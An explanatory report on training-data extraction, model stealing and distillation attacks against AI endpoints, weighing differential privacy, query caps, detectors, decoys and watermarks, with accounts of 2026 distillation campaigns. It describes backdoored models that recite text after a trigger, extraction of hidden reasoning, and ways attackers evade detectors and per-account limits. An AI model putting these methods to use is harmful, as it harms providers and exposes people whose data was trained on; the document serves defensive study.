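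Without differential privacy, extraction rose steeply with repetition, but the number of copies needed varied by model. With Gemma 2 2B, 46.9% of the secrets that appeared five times were extracted, and 88.1% of those that appeared ten times. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 16.4% and 64.4%. For Gemma 3 1B, extraction stayed near zero up to ten copies and reached 61.7% at fifty. To check that repetition, not the choice of secrets, caused the increase, the researchers also trained Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 secrets at different frequencies. Extraction rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five and 98% with fifty.

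When fine-tuned without differential privacy, VaultGemma leaked 45.8% of the secrets that appeared fifty times in the fine-tuning data. Its private pretraining protects only the pretraining text, so a hospital that fine-tunes VaultGemma on its own notes still has to use differential privacy to protect them.

With DP-SGD at ε = 5, the attack failed in all 9,600 attempts, which covered four models, three training runs per model and all numbers of copies. It also failed when the attacker sampled ten answers for each secret. Clipping the gradients without adding noise was much less reliable. It delayed extraction in Llama 3.2 1B, but with fifty copies the attack extracted every secret from that model. In Gemma 3 1B, clipping raised the extraction rate at fifty copies from 61.7% to 83.3%.

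The formal guarantee does not explain why DP-SGD worked here. The privacy unit was one training example, so a secret with fifty copies has ε = 250 under group privacy, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The noise stopped these attacks, but Noor and colleagues note that attacks with stronger prompts or more samples might still succeed.

The private models also learned much less. The table shows their accuracy at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

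| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | DP-SGD at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 54.1% | 32.4% |

VaultGemma did no better than guessing among three possible answers. A model that has learned this little can't be expected to memorise phone numbers, so the zero extraction rate partly reflects poor training. The researchers used batches of only 64 examples, and private training works much better with large batches. Better settings would probably recover some accuracy, but it is unknown whether extraction would stay at zero.

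Membership tests take less work than trying to extract each record, but they seem to be a weak guide to which of the hospital's records are most exposed. Noor and colleagues tested how well membership scores predict which secrets an attacker can extract, and the predictions scored between 54 and 69 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Che and colleagues describe how a test can miss a document that can be extracted. Their model passes any test based on its loss on the document, yet recites the document after an unrelated trigger. Only someone who controls the training can build such a model, so the hospital would have to worry about it mainly when buying a model from a supplier it doesn't trust.

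### Why a smaller ε changed little in one test

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails with DP-SGD at several values of ε. Private training reduced the share of passages that an attacker could extract, but lowering ε did not cut it by orders of magnitude, and the gains were smallest for passages of 10 tokens. This result is not directly comparable with VaultGemma's zero, because the two tests measure different things.

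VaultGemma's developers counted the training passages the model reproduced when it always chose the most likely next token. Liu and colleagues calculated the highest chance any attacker could have of extracting a passage, including an attacker who adjusts the decoding at every token to suit the hidden text, and allowed billions of queries. A passage can therefore count as extractable in Liu and colleagues' test even if the model never produces it in the VaultGemma test.

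The length of the passage matters too. The threshold in the comparison of defences was 2^32 queries, about 4.3 billion. A 10-token passage falls within that threshold if the attacker has, on average, about a 1 in 9 chance of getting each token right. A language model can often predict ordinary English that well without having seen the passage. For 50 tokens, the average chance must be about 64% per token, which is much harder to reach without memorisation. Emails also contain many greetings, signatures and legal notices that anyone could complete.

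Their other experiments support this explanation. In GPT-2 fine-tuned on the emails, passages from the training data were usually only a little easier to extract than passages the model had never seen, and some of the unseen ones were also easy to extract. Differential privacy can narrow this gap without necessarily making both kinds of passage harder to extract. If most of the extractable text is predictable anyway, a smaller ε cannot prevent its extraction. The VaultGemma and GPT-2 results are therefore compatible, because private training can remove the effect of rare passages on the model while common phrases remain easy to produce.

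### When a cap on queries helps

How well a query cap prevents extraction depends on how many queries it takes to extract a passage. Liu and colleagues call an endpoint (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to extract any protected passage of at least l tokens. If even one such passage can be extracted on the first query, b is 0.

Repeatedly sampling answers would take far too long for large b, so they estimate it from the model's own predictions:

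1. Feed the true passage to the model and record the rank of each correct token among all possible next tokens.
2. For a token of rank r, take 1/r as the attacker's best chance. An attacker who limits the model to its r likeliest tokens, and makes them equally likely, gets the right one that often.
3. If the rank is lower than the API lets the attacker reach, use the model's own probability for the token.
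4. Multiply the chances for all l tokens to get p, and calculate b = −log₂ p.

Suppose that in a passage of 50 tokens the correct token ranks first 46 times, and that the other four have ranks 2, 4, 8 and 16. Then p = 1/(2 × 4 × 8 × 16) = 1/1,024, and b = 10. A real attacker doesn't know the ranks in advance and would usually need more queries, so the estimate probably overstates the risk.

The table shows the average effort under a cap of 1,000 queries a day for each account.

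| b | Queries needed | One account | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | At once | At once |
| 10 | 1,024 | Just over a day | At once |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,049 days | 10.5 days |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 11,800 years | 118 years |

The cap makes no difference at b = 0. Long stretches of the Harry Potter text extracted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet were close to b = 0, so a few hundred requests were enough. At b = 32, practically no one can extract the passage, even with many accounts. The cap matters most in between, around b = 20, where its effect depends on whether the operator can stop one person from opening 100 accounts.

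These figures are averages. A 99% chance of success takes 4.6 times as many queries, which is about 13 years on one account at b = 20.

The table also covers only attackers who want one particular passage. An attacker who would accept any of M protected passages could need up to M times fewer queries. If the hospital's notes contain 1,000 passages at b = 20, the guarantee for the collection drops to about b = 10, or roughly a thousand queries. A cap that protects Anna's note from someone looking for it may therefore do little against someone who collects any protected passage the model outputs.

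### Training a model not to recite

Differential privacy has to be part of training from the start, but a provider can apply other defences to a finished model. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, already reduces verbatim copying. *ParaPO* (2025) adds a round of training in which the model learns to prefer a paraphrase to the memorised original.

Liu and colleagues tested further training and API limits on Llama 3.1 8B, with passages from a collection of books as the protected text. In the original model, 20% of the passages were extractable within 2^32 queries. Instruction tuning and ParaPO together reduced the share to 0.4%. Limiting how many of the most likely next tokens the API exposes reduced it further, to 0.03%. This limit restricts what each query can achieve but does not restrict the number of queries, which a provider could also cap.

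On this measure, the combination achieved a much larger reduction than a smaller ε did for GPT-2, although the models, texts and kinds of training differ too much for a direct comparison. The reductions were measured in tests, not guaranteed by a proof, and 0.03% is still 3 passages in every 10,000. *ParaPO* lists two further limitations. Its experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models memorise more. The method also targets exact copying, so a model may still reveal the same events or personal facts in other words.

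Post-training can also hide memorised text without removing it. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that fine-tuning brought back verbatim recall of books in commercial models. A provider that lets customers fine-tune its model through the endpoint therefore has to test the fine-tuned versions for extraction too. A cap on queries to the original model doesn't cover them.

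## Does it stop model extraction? Laboratory evidence

Differential privacy is designed to protect training records from attacks such as membership inference and training-data extraction, but it does not protect the model itself from extraction. Simple models can be copied with so few queries that any query limit strict enough to stop the attack would be too strict for honest users. Large language models are much harder to copy exactly, so most experiments on them measure how well a smaller model learns to imitate the larger one.

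### Solving for the parameters

Each score from a logistic regression gives an attacker one linear equation, so a classifier that uses d measurements takes d + 1 queries to copy. If p is the probability of pneumonia that the endpoint returns for a patient's measurements x, the equation is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β

Here w·x is the sum of the measurements, each multiplied by its weight, and β is a constant. With two measurements, three invented patients are enough (rounded figures):

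| Measurements sent | Score returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.27 | −1 | β = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | First weight = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.73 | 1 | Second weight = 2 |

Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions for several public datasets this way. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on every test input. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance and send them in one batch. The number of queries depends on the number of measurements the model uses, not on the amount of training data, so a model trained on a million patients is as easy to copy as one trained on a thousand. Copying a model with 30 measurements takes 31 queries, about as many as a clinician sends in a day, so any cap low enough to prevent copying would also block normal clinical use.

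Small neural networks take more queries to copy, because the equations are nonlinear and the attacker has to solve them approximately. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 94.3% of random inputs. Agreement rose to 99.8% with 4,450 queries and 99.99% with 11,125. A lifetime quota of 10,000 queries would still allow the copy with 99.8% agreement.

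Less detailed answers can make extraction harder. Rounding the scores to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack on multiclass regressions. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels. Without scores, the attacker has to find inputs where the label changes and train a copy on them. This took an average of 827 queries to reach 99% agreement for models with two classes. For models with more classes, it took about 26,000 to reach 99.9%, so the quota would hinder an attacker with fewer than three accounts.

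### What private training changes

Tramèr and his co-authors also explain why differential privacy in training does not prevent copying. A training program that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero is perfectly private, because no record affects the result, yet an attacker can recover the zeros by solving the equations. The same applies to a useful model trained with DP-SGD, which adds its noise during training. The endpoint then computes every score from fixed weights, so the equations stay exact. NIST takes the same view in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks.

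Private training does limit what a thief can learn about patients from the copy. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the risk on a model trained to recognise 40 people's faces. An earlier attack needed about 20,600 queries through the endpoint to reconstruct one recognisable face, or roughly 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr's team copied the model with 41,216 queries and reconstructed all the faces on their own computer. This took about a twentieth of the queries, so a rate limit that looks adequate against the direct attack may not stop it. If the hospital trains its classifier with differential privacy, copying it adds nothing to Anna's privacy loss, because the copy is computed from the output of private training.

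Tramèr and colleagues suggested protecting the model itself by applying differential privacy to its parameters, so that a caller could not use the answers to distinguish between two very similar models. They left open how to do this and how much noise it would take.

### Random answers near the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its label switches from one class to the other. Attackers who see only labels concentrate their queries there, because labels far from the boundary tell them little about its position. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, proposed a "boundary differentially private layer" that makes these answers unreliable. It works on classifiers with two labels:

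1. If the layer has already randomised the answer to exactly this query, return the stored answer.
2. Otherwise, compute the true label.
3. Raise and lower each measurement by a fixed amount Δ, one at a time, and check whether the label changes.
4. If it never changes, return the true label.
5. If it changes, keep the true label with probability 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1)/(2 + 2e^ε) and flip it otherwise. Store and return the result.

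The true label stays unchanged 84% of the time at ε = 1. At ε = 0.01, the value in the main experiments, that falls to 53.5%, which is close to chance. For a model with 113 input measurements, the third step takes 226 extra predictions per query.

The name suggests the usual guarantee, but the definition concerns something else:

| | Ordinary differential privacy | Boundary differential privacy |
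|---|---|---|
| The definition compares | Two training sets that differ in one record | Two queries close to the decision boundary |
| An attacker cannot easily tell | Whether a record was in the data | Whether the two queries have the same true label |
| The guarantee protects | A person in the training data | The exact position of the boundary |

Away from the decision boundary, a boundary differential privacy layer returns the model's label without noise. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise "boundary differential privacy with ε = 0.01" for a classifier that reveals whether a particular person was in its training data.

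Zheng and his co-authors tested the layer on a mushroom dataset and a census dataset, using a logistic regression and a small neural network for each. After the first 5,000 queries, the layer lowered the copy's agreement with the original on inputs near the boundary by up to 12%. Flipping labels at random for all inputs did 5% to 7% worse. In three of the four tests, more than 80% of all answers were still correct after 20,000 queries. But the wrong answers all concern borderline cases, which in a medical classifier are the patients for whom a clinician most needs its help.

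Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, studied this trade-off mathematically. They considered a defence that returns a fair coin toss for every query in some region. Under their assumptions, a copy trained on the answers disagrees with the original about as often as an honest user, such as one of the hospital's clinicians, receives a wrong answer. In the figures published for the boundary layer, the copy agreed with the original only about 62% of the time at 1,000 queries, while honest users received correct answers 90% of the time. Xian, Hong and Ding attribute this gap to the small number of queries.

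### Does it hold for any number of queries?

Zheng and colleagues claim that an attacker cannot learn the boundary within the protected zone, no matter how many queries they send. But their definition and proof cover two answers at a time, not what thousands of answers reveal together. The store of past answers catches only exact repeats, so an attacker could change one measurement by a tiny amount and get fresh noise each time. At ε = 0.01, the majority label among about 800 such variants would be right about 98% of the time, as long as they all lie on the same side of the boundary. At ε = 1, about nine variants would give the same accuracy.

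Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, point out that the extraction rate in the boundary layer experiments could approach 90% with many queries. This is consistent with the claim about the boundary, because a copy can be imprecise on borderline cases and still agree with the original almost everywhere else. But it shows that protecting the boundary is a weak defence against theft.

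They also built an attack on noisy answers. For the hospital's 30 measurements, the attacker would choose 31 queries, send each one r times, average the answers and solve the equations. The attacker doubles r until the averages are precise enough. Against the boundary layer, the copies kept more than 80% agreement with the originals on all four datasets. But Yan and colleagues used ε = 1, which adds much less noise than 0.01, and they do not mention the store of past answers. With the store in place, the attacker would learn nothing new from exact repeats and would have to alter each query slightly.

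Their own defence makes the noise grow as a caller learns more. A monitor compares each query and its answer with the training data, subtracts what earlier queries had already revealed, and adds the rest to a running total L. The operator chooses a tolerable leakage L_t and a total budget ε. The next answer then gets

ε_i = √(p · (L_t − L)), with p = 9ε²/(4L_t³)

The value of p makes the area under this curve equal to ε, so the budget runs out when the leakage reaches the limit. For L_t = 10 and ε = 20/3, the curve gives these values, which the boundary layer would turn into the survival rates in the last column:

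| Share of tolerable leakage used | ε for the next answer | Chance that a borderline label survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 84% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 79% |
| 90% | 0.32 | 70% |
| 100% | 0 | 50% |

In their tests, the method held the copies to between 50% and 60% accuracy, little better than guessing between two labels. The protected model's own accuracy ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on the settings. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the method slows extraction but does not stop it, works less well for models with many inputs, and does not solve the problem of colluding accounts. A separate total for each account gives an attacker with ten accounts ten full budgets, while a shared total lets one attacker make the answers worse for every clinician.

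### One layer of a commercial language model

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, call it impractical to recover all the parameters of a model that has billions of them. But attackers have stolen parts of commercial models.

The last layer of a language model multiplies h internal numbers by a matrix to produce a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. There may be 50,000 scores, but they can vary in only h independent ways. An attacker who collects more than h lists of scores can find h, the model's width, by counting how many of the lists are linearly independent. The attacker can also recover the matrix from these lists, up to a change of coordinates.

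In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final weight matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They found that the models' hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

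The attack shows that a rate limit gives little protection when each response includes token scores. An API that returns the scores of only five tokens is still vulnerable if callers can raise any token's score, because they can push each token into the top five in turn. With one token as a reference, each request reveals four new scores, so a full list of 50,000 scores takes 12,500 requests, and 1,024 lists take about 13 million. A single account would need five months at 60 requests a minute, but only about two days at 4,000 a minute. Removing either the scores or the ability to adjust them stops this route at any request rate.

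### Copying a language model from its answers

Even when an API returns only text, an attacker can copy the model by training another one on its answers. In October 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared six such attacks and ten defences in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*. In the comparison of attacks, the target was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and each attacker trained a copy from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. By default, an attacker could send 1,000 queries, which takes about 17 minutes at 60 queries a minute.

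They varied the number of queries for four of the attacks. SeqKD, the simplest, trains the copy directly on the victim's answers. SODA does the same, then trains the copy to prefer the victim's answers to its own. Model Leeching puts its queries into templates and keeps only the final answer from each reply. QEDKS starts from a few questions and generates follow-up questions from the replies. The table gives the copies' average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

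| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| SODA | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% |

Using a hundred times as many queries brought almost no gain, and two of the copies got worse. In some cases the copies also became less like the victim. With SeqKD, the similarity between the copy's and the victim's answers fell from 0.34 to 0.14, where 1 means identical, and the copy started to repeat itself. The researchers did not tune training separately for each number of queries, so better settings might avoid some of this decline.

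The copy made with 100 queries probably kept the abilities it started with and learned little from the victim, since 100 answers cannot teach much general knowledge or mathematics. Meta had already trained the 8-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, and the benchmark's tables do not give its score before extraction, so the result does not show that 100 queries are enough to steal a language model. A copy can learn more from a victim with a special skill. In the experiments of Nie and colleagues, the victim had extra training in school mathematics, and the copy gained 96% of that advantage from generated text.

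Operators cannot use the benchmark to decide how tight a cap should be, because all its query numbers are small next to those in real campaigns against commercial models. Even 10,000 queries take less than three hours at 60 a minute. More elaborate training did not make up for a lack of queries either. With 1,000 queries, the two remaining attacks, LoRD and GAD, scored 57.4% and 55.8%, below plain SeqKD.

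### Detecting a copyist

A provider could also look for queries that seem to come from a copyist and then block or slow the account. The benchmark includes three detectors, which turn each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning:

- PRADA checks whether the distances between an account's queries follow the bell curve typical of honest users.
- SEAT looks at how many pairs of queries are very similar.
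- MMD measures how far a group of queries as a whole differs from ordinary traffic.

Each detector judged queries in batches of 50. The researchers tested SeqKD, which mostly sends questions that real users have asked chatbots, and QEDKS, whose templates and follow-up questions form a recognisable pattern.

| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
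| MMD | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 4 |
| SEAT | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |

MMD and SEAT detected every batch from the attack that used artificial queries and almost none from the attack that used natural ones. Liu and colleagues explain that the detectors examine only the queries, not what the caller does with the answers. The detectors therefore cannot identify an attacker who sends the same queries as honest users.

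Four honest batches are too few to measure false alarms. The researchers set the thresholds of MMD and PRADA so that about 5% of honest batches would exceed them. A clinician who sends 30 queries a day fills 20 batches in about a month, and would typically set off one false alarm in that time. If one account in 1,000 belonged to a copyist, a detector that caught every copyist but had this 5% false alarm rate would flag about 50 honest accounts along with the copyist's each time it checked one batch from every account.

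Here too, an attacker can use multiple accounts. Spreading 1,000 queries over 100 accounts leaves only ten per account, too few to fill a batch. The operator could judge the queries of all accounts together, but Zheng and colleagues warn that this causes many false alarms and may lead the operator to shut down the service early.

### Altered answers and decoys

Some defences make the answers less useful for training a copy, without restricting the caller. Liu and colleagues tested three of them at 1,000 queries, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the victim and a 7-billion-parameter one as the copy. ADS changes how the victim chooses its tokens, DOGe retrains the victim's final layer, and Trace Rewriting rewrites each finished answer. The table gives the copies' average test scores.

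| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The defence lowered a copy's score by at most 3.5 points, and in two cases the copy did slightly better with the defence than without it. The benchmark measures the copies but not how the altered answers affect honest users, so it cannot show whether even these small losses justified any harm to those users.

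*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) compared defences on both counts. Their method, Knowledge Trap, is designed to waste the copyist's queries. They prepared 1,500 true but useless facts for each field, such as obsolete medical theories, and linked each fact to three others. When a session looks suspicious, the endpoint still answers correctly but adds a sentence that mentions one of these decoys. Attack programs that base their next question on the previous answer then ask about the decoy, and the reply leads them to more decoys.

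The victim was GPT-4.1, and the attacker had 500 queries. "Agreement" is how often the copy's answer matched the victim's, averaged over five tests in medicine, finance and law. The last column is the reported loss for honest users.

| Defence | Copy's agreement | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Random changes to the answers | 42.6% | 2.1% |
| A watermark in the answers (DRW) | 43.1% | 4.8% |
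| PRADA | 43.6% | 0.4% |
| Decoys built into the model (HoneypotNet) | 42.4% | 1.5% |
| Knowledge Trap | 37.8% | 0.0% |

Knowledge Trap did best, but its effect depends on how the attacker works. On the medical test MedQA, it lowered agreement by 8.2 points when the attacker used one session, but by only 1.1 points when they split the same queries among 20 sessions. Dai and Dong also found that it had almost no effect on attackers who use a fixed list of questions.

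The defence showed no loss on 8,242 benchmark questions, none of which triggered the trap. A long working session might trigger it, because the suspicion score rises with the number of queries in a session. By the published formula and settings, any caller who asks questions of eight or more tokens passes the threshold after 179 queries. A clinician would then still get correct answers, but each would end with a remark on a subject such as the theory of the four humours.

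### Marks of ownership

An operator that cannot prevent copying can try to prove it afterwards by hiding a statistical signal in its answers and looking for it in the suspected copy. In the benchmark, these signals hardly ever survived. One test, Radioactivity, seemed to detect the signal in a QEDKS copy trained on marked answers, a result with about a 1 in 40 million probability of occurring by chance. It gave almost the same figure for a QEDKS copy trained on unmarked answers, so the result was not evidence that the signal had survived.

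DuFFin compares a suspect model's answers to test questions with the victim model's. In most comparisons, it ranked copies as less similar to the victim than supposedly unrelated models. Three of the four unrelated models were smaller Qwen models, which may naturally answer much like a large Qwen model. An operator who relied on this test could accuse the wrong company.

An older approach puts the mark into the model itself. The owner adds a "trigger set" of unusual inputs with chosen labels to the training data, for example 100 traffic signs in a collection of animals and vehicles. A stolen copy should repeat the chosen labels more often than an unrelated model would. With ten possible labels, an unrelated model would match at least 20 of the 100 by luck about once in 500 cases, and at least 15 about once in 14. The proof therefore quickly loses its value as a stolen copy reproduces fewer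 of the chosen labels.

Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, found that private training weakens a model's memorisation of the trigger sets used to check ownership. A trigger set works only if the model memorises a few odd examples, and DP-SGD clips and hides the influence of such examples. They trained more than 1,000 models on three sets of small images, with ε = 3 in the private runs. Combining the two protections left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, but the share of triggers the model memorised fell significantly on all three sets. Adjusting the settings did not preserve both protections, but changing the ownership check so that it no longer depended on what DP-SGD suppresses resolved the conflict.

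A defence against copying can undo the privacy guarantee. Yan and colleagues propose a monitor that compares every query with the training data and adjusts the noise accordingly. If the hospital trained its classifier privately and then added this monitor, the answers would depend on the raw records again, and post-processing would no longer protect Anna. An ordinary rate limit only counts requests, so the hospital can combine it with private training without weakening the guarantee.

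## Distillation campaigns against commercial models

The benchmark of extraction attacks on language models used at most 10,000 queries. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI described distillation campaigns against their own endpoints, the largest with more than 151 million exchanges, and US security agencies published advice on resisting them. Nearly all the figures come from the targeted companies, and outsiders can check few of them, but they are still the best evidence of how per-account limits work against someone determined to copy a model.

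### Anthropic's first count

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of training their models on answers from Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding |
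| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use of tools |

Each account sent about 670 exchanges on average. Under a limit of 60 requests a minute, an account could send that many in about eleven minutes, and it would never reach a lifetime quota of 10,000. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts, which means an average of at least 3,400 exchanges each, so a quota of 10,000 might have stopped its busiest ones.

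The developers reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to foreign models. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, this happened within hours.

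Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts with each other. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. In other cases, hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, each of which would have looked harmless on its own. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

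Rate limits may have helped indirectly, because they are one reason to spread traffic over many accounts, and doing so left traces. But Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers would have needed false accounts anyway.

### Reports from Google and OpenAI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. At 60 prompts a minute, a single account could send 100,000 in about 28 hours. Google reports that its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the model's full reasoning. It attributes such attempts to companies and researchers around the world.

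On the same day, 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get round OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

On 30 September, OpenAI gave more detail about another campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators targeted "protected reasoning", the model's internal record of how it works through a task, which customers normally don't see. A copyist wants this record because it shows a student model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. The operators got the model itself to reproduce hidden material in a visible form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database.

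The campaign began on 1 July at low volume. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests of this kind from more than 4,000 users, and then traced related activity to a cluster of more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the cluster by 28 July. It named Moonshot as the origin of a core group, but did not publish how many of the users had links to Moonshot or how many requests succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

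### How little each account sent

Later disclosures give enough detail to estimate the daily traffic per account. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic published its second public count in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It covers seven Chinese developers, including Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and Xiaomi.

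| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

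Most of the counts are rounded, and the Zhipu row assumes that the 273 accounts carried all of the traffic. The accounts may also have sent requests that the companies didn't count as distillation. Even so, a limit of 60 requests a minute allows 86,400 a day, and Alibaba's accounts used about 1% of that at the campaign's peak. In the spring, they averaged fewer than the 30 exchanges a day that a clinician might send.

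Token limits would not have helped much either. If every exchange at Alibaba's peak had carried 100,000 input tokens, each account would have used 86 million a day, while Anthropic's lowest standard paid tier in late 2026 allows 720 million.

A much stricter cap would have made the campaign more expensive without ending it. At 100 requests per account per day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts for its peak traffic, not many more than the number Anthropic counted in the spring. The same cap would also block a programmer whose AI agent sends several hundred requests in an afternoon.

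### Collecting answers from other people's questions

Some of the developers needed few prompts of their own because they used their customers'. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as if their own models, such as Moonshot's Kimi, had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi instead replayed its users' past sessions through Claude.

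These requests were natural questions, relayed from people who had their own tasks to do. In laboratory tests, detectors that look only at queries missed nearly all the attacks built on natural questions. Anthropic therefore had to rely on other signs, such as the network of accounts that carried the traffic.

A developer can obtain training data without sending any requests. Some proxy services save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, used transcripts bought from data vendors, and Anthropic believes MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company to collect such conversations. Limits on SenseTime's accounts could not have prevented its purchases. The provider would have to find the proxy service, whose customers may each use Claude in an ordinary way.

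The practice also exposes the people who typed the questions. The relayed sessions contained hundreds of users' names, email addresses and company data. If a hospital's staff used such a service for patients' notes, the notes could end up in the training data of a model the staff had never heard of. Only that model's developer could protect them with differential privacy.

### The joint advisory

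On 8 September, three US agencies published their assessment in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They are the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and write that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies recommend three immediate actions:

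1. Detect unusual prompts, accounts and networks. Warning signs include new accounts that reach their maximum usage at once, and single subscriptions that process as much as a whole company.
2. Subtly alter the answers to suspected copyists, so that the copies gain less from them.
3. Share intelligence among model developers, cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign spread over several services may look small on each.

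Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also advise providers to watch for accounts that run around the clock. Providers may limit the depth of reasoning in suspicious cases, vary the style of the answers, or send the caller to a weaker model without saying so. They should also tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model, presumably so that their tests don't measure the weakened version.

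The advice to alter answers has little experimental support so far. The three defences that do this in the language-model benchmark lowered the copied model's score by at most 3.5 points. Providers might do better by giving suspected distillers a much weaker model, which none of those defences did, but mistakenly flagging an honest customer would then do more harm.

The agencies also suggest adding differentially private noise to the model's outputs, together with rate limits and monitoring. They acknowledge that stronger privacy makes the answers less useful. Noise may well make copying harder, but differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction, so a provider that adopted this advice would have to measure how much the noise slows copying.

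### Verification, fingerprints and hidden reasoning

Providers still have rate limits, but most of the defences they describe against distillation work in other ways. Identity checks make it harder to open an account, traffic analysis links related accounts, and hiding the model's reasoning reduces what each answer reveals.

In February, Anthropic tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. By September it could require customers to verify their identity if it saw signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it banned those who failed. Sellers of access have adapted by forging identity documents and, if that fails, travelling to poor countries to recruit real people for in-person checks, according to Uren, who draws on Zilan Qian's profile of the grey market. Customers in China still pay 70% to 90% less than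 the official price, partly because the sellers use free sign-up credits, split subscriptions and sell the conversation logs. The cost of an account is therefore a weaker barrier than official prices suggest.

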